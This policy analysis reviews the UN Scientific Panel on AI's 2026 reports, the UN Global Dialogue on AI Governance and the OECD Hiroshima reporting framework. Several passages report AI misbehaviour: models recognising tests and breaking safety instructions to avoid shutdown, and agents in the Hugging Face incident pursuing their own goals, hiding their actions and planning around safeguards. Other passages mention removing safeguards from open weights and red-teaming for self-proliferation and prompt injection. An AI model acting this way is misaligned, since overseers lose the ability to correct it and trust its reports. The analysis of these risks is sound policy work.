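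Bengio and Ressa explained how the panel had worked at the General Assembly on 19 June (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The panel chose seven themes and set up a working group for each. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the text. During a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members also formed a small editorial group, open to anyone on the panel, to make urgent decisions. The panel held more than 60 virtual meetings in total.

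The report came out on 1 July, 120 days after the first meeting. Bengio said this was too little time for a comprehensive assessment, so the panel called the report "preliminary" and promised its first full annual report for 2027.

Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had been surprisingly easy to overcome, but that the need for consensus had pulled the 40 scientists towards the centre. She described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Diplomats could not weaken the text, but by her account the members' own search for agreement did. According to a disclaimer in the report, the findings reflect broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point.

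### Seven domains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorts its findings by working group. The table gives each group's main point and one figure or example from the report.

| Domain | Main finding | Figure or example |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Capabilities are growing faster than researchers can measure them | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
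| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built systems bring gains where local services can make use of them | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes |
| Economy | Gains depend on skills, data and reorganisation, and nobody knows who will receive them | Forecasts run from under 1% of extra productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output |
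| Security and environment | AI agents greatly widen the range of possible attacks | Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Systems built to persuade matter more than single false items | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages badly and exposes children to greater risks | A translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia |
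| Management and governance | Many governance tools exist, but few people check whether they work | The panel counted over 40 types |

The UN panel covers a much wider range of topics than the 2026 Safety Report, which had dropped bias, privacy and the environment. But the panel often treats them thinly. It gives a few short paragraphs to discrimination by AI systems, a central worry behind the EU rules delayed in July. A regulator would learn from them that the problem exists and where to find the research, but not how to test recruitment software for it.

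The strongest evidence in the report is on narrow questions. In one randomised trial, researchers gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye different kinds of help with mathematics. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave hints and guided them step by step did 127% better. In a later assessment, the chatbot group underperformed, but this harm was much smaller in the guided tutor group. The panel concludes that the design of an educational tool matters more than access to one, which seems right for this case.

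The panel is less convincing on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. But the American figure covers only the youngest workers, and the panel does not show that the Danish figure covers a comparable group. The panel is more careful in its list of evidence gaps, where it concedes that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

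The panel's findings on concentration are the most relevant to the national retreats. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Companies produced 91% of the year's notable models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. So when the United States loosens its rules for frontier developers, most other governments lose a protection they did not help create and cannot replace on their own.

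### Safeguards that depend on goodwill

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, as summarised on the UN's web page for it, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel says this is because frontier developers mostly design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosure, but without independent testing of the kind common for medicines and aircraft, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". The American order of 2023, since repealed, had reduced that dependence.

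Better access to test results would solve only part of the problem. Like the Safety Report, the panel warns that models can recognise tests, and it cites laboratory cases in which they violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Companies have the most control over misuse when a model stays on their servers, though the panel judges even this control "currently insufficient". Once a model's weights are public, the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

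The panel describes some responses, including tests in which a model carries out tasks in a realistic environment, methods for detecting dishonesty from a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. All have practical limits. Realistic tests cost more than quizzes, and outside evaluators need deeper access to closed models to study their internal workings.

The panel also criticizes existing rules and codes as fragmented and insufficient. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel should have built on instruments already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. They fear that states will turn to improvised measures if existing law comes to seem useless. Their example is an American export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide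 for 18 days. The panel's narrower claim, that few people have measured whether governance tools work, is hard to dispute, but a government could quote it to justify delaying a law. A government could use the evidence dilemma, which the panel takes from the Safety Report, in the same way.

### Advice from a panel that may not advise

The report recommends no policies because resolution 79/325 forbids it to do so. The co-chairs inherited this rule and defend it by arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The rule probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, since states could accept the panel without fearing that it would later tell them what to do.

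In practice the members come close to recommending policy and sometimes do so. They write that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. Both statements are effectively recommendations, though they do not say which country should pass which law. It is also hard to report that safeguards are inadequate without implying that someone should improve them.

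Two other passages favour the UN itself. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists, and writes that a global AI fund, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises the fund, arguing that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. Whatever the fund's merits, the panel was unwise to speak well of the Secretary-General's own proposal without weighing alternatives, because it has to show its independence from the UN.

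Salvaggio (2026) makes the accusation in the title of *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but calls one line of the panel's report sensible. That line attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. People make those decisions, so the line counts against the accusation.

### The first thematic brief

The panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

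The brief gives two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI and others had neglected basic cybersecurity, and better practice would have prevented the breach. The panel calls this the immediate lesson but takes more seriously the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, stronger passwords and tighter networks will not be enough, because a capable agent may understand a safeguard and plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the lack of proof as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

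The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief as an advance unedited version. This allowed the panel to publish about two months after the incident, while governments were still deciding how to respond, but with less checking. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, cited incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as models, but said these practices might not be enough for more capable agents.

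### A faster design than the climate and biodiversity panels

Two older bodies do similar work in other fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on global warming, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on the loss of species and habitats. Oweke explains that in both bodies, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and an IPBES assessment takes about three. The UN panel must report every year, and governments do not approve its text.

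The UN panel gives up one advantage of government approval. Officials who have approved a climate summary line by line cannot easily claim afterwards that it misrepresents the science. But each of them can also delay or soften a sentence, and Oweke notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate policy has grown more politicised. With the United States opposed to the UN panel's existence, an approval session in 2026 might have produced a weaker report or none. Without such a session, governments can more easily ignore the report because they have not endorsed it. This trade-off seems worthwhile for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but the first full annual report will be a better test than a preliminary one.

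The panel also had to write its own rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, how authors prepare reports and how the body reaches decisions. Resolution 79/325 left these matters open, so the UN panel's members had to settle them while drafting their first report. Oweke considers this a lot to ask of 40 people who meet mostly online, few of whom know UN politics.

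The UN panel also differs from the IPCC and the Safety Report in its use of outside review. The IPCC's long cycles allow several rounds of comments on its drafts, and the Safety Report sends its drafts to specialists, companies and national nominees. The UN panel describes no comparable round for its July report, and Bengio told the Assembly that it might set up a way to consult outside experts later. An outside specialist would probably have caught two mistakes in the report, though neither affects a main finding. In the summary, more than 60% of American jobs in 2018 are new since 1945, but in the body of the report the figure is roughly 60% and the starting year is 1940. The panel also supports a claim about gains from AI teaching tools with a 2017 study of a programme that gave laptops to children.

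### The dispute over independence

Critics have questioned the panel's independence from companies, donors, states and the UN. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm, and notes that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. There is a case for including such people, because much of the knowledge about frontier models exists only inside companies, as the panel itself complains. But the panel works by consensus, so a few members can soften its wording, even though four out of 40 could not win a vote.

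Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the July report. They object that outsiders cannot check whether the panel has been captured, though they say they have no evidence that it has and do not doubt the members' integrity. The report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts, separate cash from help in kind or state any conditions. The panel has also not published its members' declarations of interest.

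The criticism about donors is hard to answer. The secretariat acknowledges in the report that the panel could not have done its work without these four donors, so "existing resources" were evidently not enough. A list of names arguably meets the resolution's demand that contributions be public, but it falls short of the "full transparency" that paragraph 11 gives as the reason for it. None of the donors is the US government, so an American retreat cannot directly cut off this money. A small group of donors can still lose interest, though, and Bengio asked for more funds in his speech to the Assembly.

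The case for publishing members' interests is good but less clear-cut, because other scientific bodies have different practices. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel's secrecy is therefore not unusual, but the panel seems to lack a known committee with the power to review a declaration and exclude a member from a subject.

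Tucker and colleagues also argue that the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some well-known panel members, and too little to everyday harms. This is their weakest criticism, because the report devotes long passages to neglected languages, unequal access, children's rights and discrimination, and only one of its seven domains is mainly about security. The criticism applies more to the report's publicity. They object more convincingly that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but bases many of its claims about capabilities on data from developers or people close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. They want the panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations and the members' disagreements.

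States could exert influence too. Resolution 79/325 excludes UN staff from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but not government employees, and the panel's *Panel Members* page lists government and international organisations as one of the members' backgrounds. All 40 members have promised not to take instructions from any government. Tucker and colleagues ask whether states filter the panel's reports, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The available evidence suggests that they don't, since nothing in the resolution provides for states to approve the reports, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content.

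The secretariat's position is more awkward. Governments had not wanted ODET to run it alone, and staff from ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies take part. But ODET coordinates the work, raises the money and handles the press, and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, has his own policies to promote. In the UN press release for the July report, Gill called some of its findings "independently verified", although the panel had reviewed existing research and verified nothing itself. The three people who helped draft and edit the report, all from the United Nations University, answered to the panel on matters of substance, which does protect the text. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat, and pooled funding so that no donor's money can be tied to a particular report.

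The dispute sharpened after the September brief. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if such ties had no influence on the panel's work, a government could use them to dismiss findings it dislikes. Yet the brief, published four days before the article, concerned OpenAI's own agents and severely criticised both the security failures and the way the industry trains its models, so it did little to protect the company.

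The UN's standing answer in the panel's FAQ is that members must disclose their interests and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. In the September press release for the brief, the UN repeated that it neither reviews nor approves the findings. Ressa was franker in June, when she told the Assembly that the panel felt pulled by both governments and an industry-funded field, and that it had "held the line". None of these replies includes the size of a donation or a member's declaration of interests. The panel and the UN could publish both before the annual report due in May 2027 without changing the resolution.

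## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN panel may present evidence but may not recommend policies. Governments are supposed to discuss what to do about that evidence at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting that is also open to companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly created both bodies in resolution 79/325. It gave the Dialogue little more power than the panel, since participants can discuss policies but cannot adopt them.

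### Two days a year and a summary

In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries. The paragraph then lists seven themes:

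- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- help for countries that lack skills, computing power or access to AI;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Safety is the first item in the list, but the sentence introducing the list is about development. Military AI is outside the scope of both the Dialogue and the panel.

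Under paragraphs 5 to 7 of the resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve this summary, so a government that disagrees with a passage can treat it as the co-chairs' opinion.

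Paragraph 8 requires the co-chairs of the second session to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Unlike the first session, the second should therefore lead to a negotiated text, though the Assembly did not specify what form it would take.

### The resolution that dropped out

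An earlier draft, from June 2025, was more ambitious. The president of the UN General Assembly would have appointed two facilitators to lead consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance. States were to adopt that resolution before the review of the Compact, taking into account the discussions at the 2026 and 2027 sessions. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists this clause among the additions to the June draft. Two months later, the "common understandings" had replaced it.

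The loss was fairly small because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. But every government would have had to vote on such a resolution or let it pass, and diplomats could have cited it in later negotiations. Common understandings have no such settled status, and paragraph 8 does not specify who adopts them or what happens if the consultations fail. It isn't clear which governments wanted the change. The Assembly can still pass a resolution on AI governance at any time, but it no longer has a deadline for doing so.

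### What governments wanted in Geneva

The Dialogue formally opened in New York on 25 September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the day before, in the Security Council, the United States had rejected global governance of AI. The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They spent the first half of 2026 consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

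In these consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things like training, computing power and regulatory institutions) first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technologies they neither develop nor fully control, with a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Governments in that position can do little about how American companies test their models, but they can ask for cheaper computing power, so it makes sense that they would put capacity-building first.

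The two priorities overlap, since a country needs skilled people and computers to test a model. But the split affects whether the Dialogue can offset a national retreat. Governments that mainly want access to AI have little reason to press the United States or its companies for stricter rules, and some reason to avoid annoying them.

The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' figures in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 to 4,200, with the highest covering everyone who registered. At least 30 of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), a participant's account, mentions African complaints that visa refusals keep the continent's experts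 away from such meetings.

López and Tammsaar had sorted the seven themes into four clusters: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safety, and human rights. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave opportunities and divides two hours each on the first day, and safety and human rights three hours each on the second. Aneja and Gupta complain that this order put opportunities and access ahead of safety and rights, but safety and rights got more time. A more practical problem is that their sessions ran at the same time, so a small delegation had to choose between them.

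Governments' written statements differed most over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, found no reference to them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. Access to AI was a recurring theme across these divisions. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", although she also called for privacy and human oversight. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the Secretary-General's proposed global fund for AI.

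A few governments brought plans that bear more directly on safety. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, which could partly make up for the United States and the United Kingdom having narrowed or redirected theirs. But Germany could have announced the institute anywhere, and its minister did not suggest that the Dialogue had prompted it.

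### An American speech about adoption

In February 2026 the United States told the General Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were an overreach. Eight days later Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States still sent a speaker to Geneva in July. There had been a hint of this in June, when a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordination on "real-world harms" (Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

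The speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. She said that AI would bring its benefits only if it was widely adopted, and that governments could help by using it themselves and building public trust. She also offered to share American AI with partner countries. In the United Nations transcript, she does not repeat the charge of overreach or mention the UN, the panel or the Dialogue, though the transcript breaks off before the end of her last sentence.

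On safety, Strickland argued that industry, unlike government, knows the state and direction of AI development. She concluded that voluntary cooperation between them is the "only AI security approach agile enough" to deal with new problems without stifling innovation. The UN panel, which had presented its report the day before, described much the same gap in knowledge but saw it as a weakness because it leaves safety dependent on developers' goodwill. The American argument has some force where threats change faster than rules can, but it is a poor argument against requiring companies to disclose what they know, which would reduce the government's ignorance.

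Aneja and Gupta first write of the United States' "absence" from Geneva, then more accurately describe its decision to remain outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. Strickland's rank is only weak evidence of American indifference, because the EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, was also an official, though a much more senior one. Their speeches differed more than their ranks did. Viola praised the UN panel and offered to share the EU's experience of regulating AI, while Strickland hoped the spread of American technology would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy".

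Attending required very little of Washington and let it follow a process it could not stop. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Kratsios telling the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States will apparently tolerate the Dialogue as long as it remains a discussion. If so, the closer the "common understandings" due in 2027 come to being rules, the more likely the United States is to oppose them.

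### Agreement on children, less on institutions

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
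3. Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and above all protect children.
4. AI is too much for any single state, firm or organisation to govern, and the UN is well suited to bringing them together.

Few governments would object to the first two. The third seems generous to the participants, because many written statements left out human rights, but the part about children has better support. Indonesia, Iraq, Pakistan, Romania and the United States, which agree on little else about AI, all raised the protection of children in their speeches.

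None of the four points concerns the testing or control of advanced models, although most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first. Tammsaar did say in his closing speech that the safety session had discussed a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. The co-chairs probably left these ideas off the list because they did not find enough agreement on them.

They also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage quoted by the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments therefore agree on little besides the value of talking.

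### How participants and critics judged it

In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a "roadmap" with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Geneva meeting produced nothing like this, though resolution 79/325 had not given the co-chairs that task. By September the centre was more cautious. In its *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij wrote that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder.

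Experts were divided at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised two weeks after the session. Several were optimistic. They thought the panel's report had moved the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and more than one called Geneva the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that it would lead anywhere, because of the coming change of leadership at the UN and the state of relations between the major powers.

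Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, are harsher. They argue that researchers and affected communities have documented many AI harms for years, so another forum for discussing them adds little. The UN also has no legal authority to turn the discussion into commitments it could enforce. They object that neither the Dialogue nor the panel clearly identified which companies and governments were responsible for the harms. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable "red lines" for companies and governments.

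This account of the problem is largely right, but the proposed solution has little chance in the Dialogue. Member states had removed a plan for one non-binding resolution, so they are unlikely to agree on enforceable limits by 2027. Another proposal, that the Dialogue help national regulators with practical tools, is more realistic. These could include model disclosure requirements, standards for government purchases of AI and systems for reporting incidents. A country could adopt any of these without waiting for other countries, and the United States could not block it by voting no at the UN.

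Civil society groups mostly welcomed the Dialogue but wanted a larger part in it. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples were under-represented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the co-chairs to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical or biological weapons. The four areas of convergence do not include such a list.

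### New York in May 2027, and whether there is a 2028

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs, according to the Dialogue's official UN page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have about six months to prepare the session and are also responsible for the consultations on common understandings. The UN panel's first full annual report should be ready for the meeting.

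The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September 2027. Resolution 79/325 places it in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that month, although Tanner and colleagues write that it coincides with the May session. The order matters because governments are supposed to have the common understandings when they begin the review.

The UN General Assembly resolution sets no end date for the Dialogue. In paragraph 5, the Assembly "decides to convene the Dialogue annually". Paragraph 6 fixes the host conferences only for 2026 and 2027, but describes these as where the Dialogue will "initially" meet. Because sessions alternate between the two cities, the 2028 session would be in Geneva. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised nevertheless understood the Dialogue to be mandated to meet "only once more", and contrasted this with the panel's three-year remit.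 Their misunderstanding may come from paragraph 6.

Paragraph 12 is most naturally read as letting both the Dialogue and the panel continue unless the Assembly decides otherwise. It provides that the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at the review. This wording is the best argument that the two bodies lapse unless the Assembly renews them, but "may" permits a decision without requiring one, and the Assembly could easily have written in an expiry date if it had wanted one. The panel members' terms also run until February 2029. If the Dialogue ended because the Assembly made no decision at the review, the panel would presumably end too, halfway through those terms.

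The Dialogue is not guaranteed to continue, because the Assembly can end or change it by passing another resolution, at the review or any other time. It has no budget of its own, no host conference after 2027 and, once the second session is over, no task as specific as the common understandings. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no in the February vote on the panel's members, which suggests that the United States would struggle to win a majority for abolishing the Dialogue. A more likely risk is that the Dialogue continues formally but ministers stop attending.

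### Rival groupings

By the time of the Geneva session, two other groupings were competing for governments' attention. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Ten new partners joined at a summit in Washington in late June, bringing the total to 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues.

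There is little sign so far that Pax Silica or the Chinese organisation has drawn states out of the UN forum. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at a summit less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Chile, Germany and the EU joined at the same summit, and all three spoke in Geneva. Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, so it hardly duplicates the UN's work. The Chinese organisation is a closer competitor because China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI capability, which governments ranked first in the UN consultations. But experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had no Western and few African participants, and thought it offered more show than clear commitments.

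The groupings could still weaken the Dialogue even if no government leaves it. Many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, so they may hesitate to back common understandings that Washington dislikes. If China's organisation begins to supply computing power and training while the UN's global fund remains a proposal, poorer countries will have good reason to send their few AI specialists to Shanghai. The UN forum drew 163 delegations to Geneva, far broader participation than either rival has, but it has much less to offer them.

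## The OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct

The Hiroshima framework is a public questionnaire run by the OECD. It depends on companies, whereas the UN panel and the Dialogue work mainly through governments. The US government has opposed the UN bodies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all filed reports with the OECD.

### From Hiroshima to Paris

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in the city, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By December, the G7's digital ministers had adopted guiding principles for everyone who designs, builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the more detailed Hiroshima code of conduct for developers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by researchers mainly from two American policy institutes, describes the code's 11 actions as voluntary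 guidance for the whole life of an AI system. The actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on AI systems and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

Because a company could endorse the code without changing anything, G7 ministers promised in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to find ways of monitoring how companies applied it. They asked the OECD for help, and it drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups. The OECD piloted the questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants ranged from global technology companies to start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems.

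The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and less than three weeks after Trump had revoked the 2023 AI order. The G7 had asked for the framework while Biden was in office, so it was not designed to replace that order. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a law firm's account of the launch, described it as a way for companies to "showcase the efforts they have made" in a standardised form that others could compare. Those two purposes are in tension, because a company that wants to look good has little reason to make its weaknesses easy to compare.

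### Thirty-nine questions

The original questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, and almost all of them call for a written answer. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links each section to the actions in the code. The questions that matter most for safety cover five subjects:

- **Risk identification.** How does the organisation define and classify risks, including "unreasonable" ones, and does it use outside experts to assess them?
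- **Testing.** How does it test whether a model or system is fit to leave development, and how do the results affect what it does about risks?
- **Incidents.** Does it use incident reports, including other organisations', and does it share information about its own incidents with the public?
- **Security.** How does it protect unreleased model weights, how often does it review its security, and does it have a programme to detect insider threats?
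- **Content marking.** Can users tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and does the organisation use watermarks or labels to identify what its systems produce?

Other questions concern privacy, copyright, bias, staff training, research spending and support for the UN's development goals. The last section is mostly a place for respondents to describe their socially beneficial work.

Some of this overlaps with the reporting duties in Biden's order. But the order required companies to hand over their red-team results, whereas the questionnaire mainly asks how they carry out the tests. It comes closest to requesting the results in section 3, where a company has to indicate which kinds of information, such as red-team results, its public documents contain. Unlike the order, the questionnaire does not cover planned training runs or computing clusters.

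### What the OECD checks

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an international group of governments), or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The definition of AI is so broad that the first participants included a preparatory school in South Korea. China does not belong to the OECD, and no Chinese company has filed a report, so the framework lacks reports from the makers of the main open-weight alternatives to American models.

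According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The disclaimer above the OECD's public list of reports goes further, stating that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. Each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its submission.

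An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire may appear under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD states that this listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or systems, or certify that it complies with the code. This warning is important because customers could easily mistake a logo on an OECD web page for approval.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page if it gives inaccurate information, acts inconsistently with its report or goes more than a year without filing a new one. The first two grounds could help the OECD enforce the framework, but it has not explained who would investigate possible breaches. Its staff do not check the reports, so a case would probably have to start with a journalist, a competitor or an employee.

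### One question, two answers

Question 1c, the main question on testing, covers how an organisation tests, for example by red-teaming, whether a model or system is ready to move beyond development. Google's answer gives a good idea of what a reader can learn.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company evaluates its frontier models for risks such as self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, harm to children and persuasion. One team simulates attackers, and another looks for harmful content before a product launches. Outsiders look for flaws at hacking events such as DEF CON. Google has also trained AI agents to search other AI systems for weaknesses, and has used these agents to study how its own systems respond to malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

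A reader can check some of this, since DEF CON is a public event and Google says it has shared details of its work with AI agents. The answer is also a dated record, so if a later report no longer mentions tests for persuasion, anyone can notice and ask why.

But a reader cannot find out how many tests Google ran, how any model scored, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. Google writes that its tests of applications before launch help to "inform launch decisions", but does not explain what happens when an application does badly. It gives more detail in another answer, explaining that outside groups, including a government body, designed their own tests for its Gemini 1.5 model. Some worked on these full-time and others one or two days a week. Google does not name the groups there or reveal what they found.

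Anthropic answered question 1c with one sentence referring readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. About 30 of the 39 answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contain little more than such references. The company can change the Hub at any time, so someone who follows a reference today may not find what Anthropic was describing in April 2025.

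Anthropic's Hub links to the system card for each new model, a long document that covers the company's safety tests, and a patient reader may learn more there than from Google's eight paragraphs. But Anthropic would almost certainly have published the system cards without the OECD. The Hub's *Voluntary Commitments* section, which most of the answers refer to, lists the Hiroshima code as only one of several promises that the same practices are meant to fulfil. If the questionnaire mostly leads readers to documents that already existed, it makes them easier to find but offsets very little.

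### Counting the reports

Sources give different totals for the first round because reports arrived between February and December 2025, as the OECD's list shows. The OECD published 19 reports, dated 15 February to 23 April, as its first batch. Its announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, lists the Japanese company Rakuten twice, so a quick count gives 20. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed the twentieth report in late May, in time for the OECD's analysis that September. Four more organisations, including Amazon, reported in October and November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues examined. The Indian company Infosys filed the twenty-fifth on 29 December.

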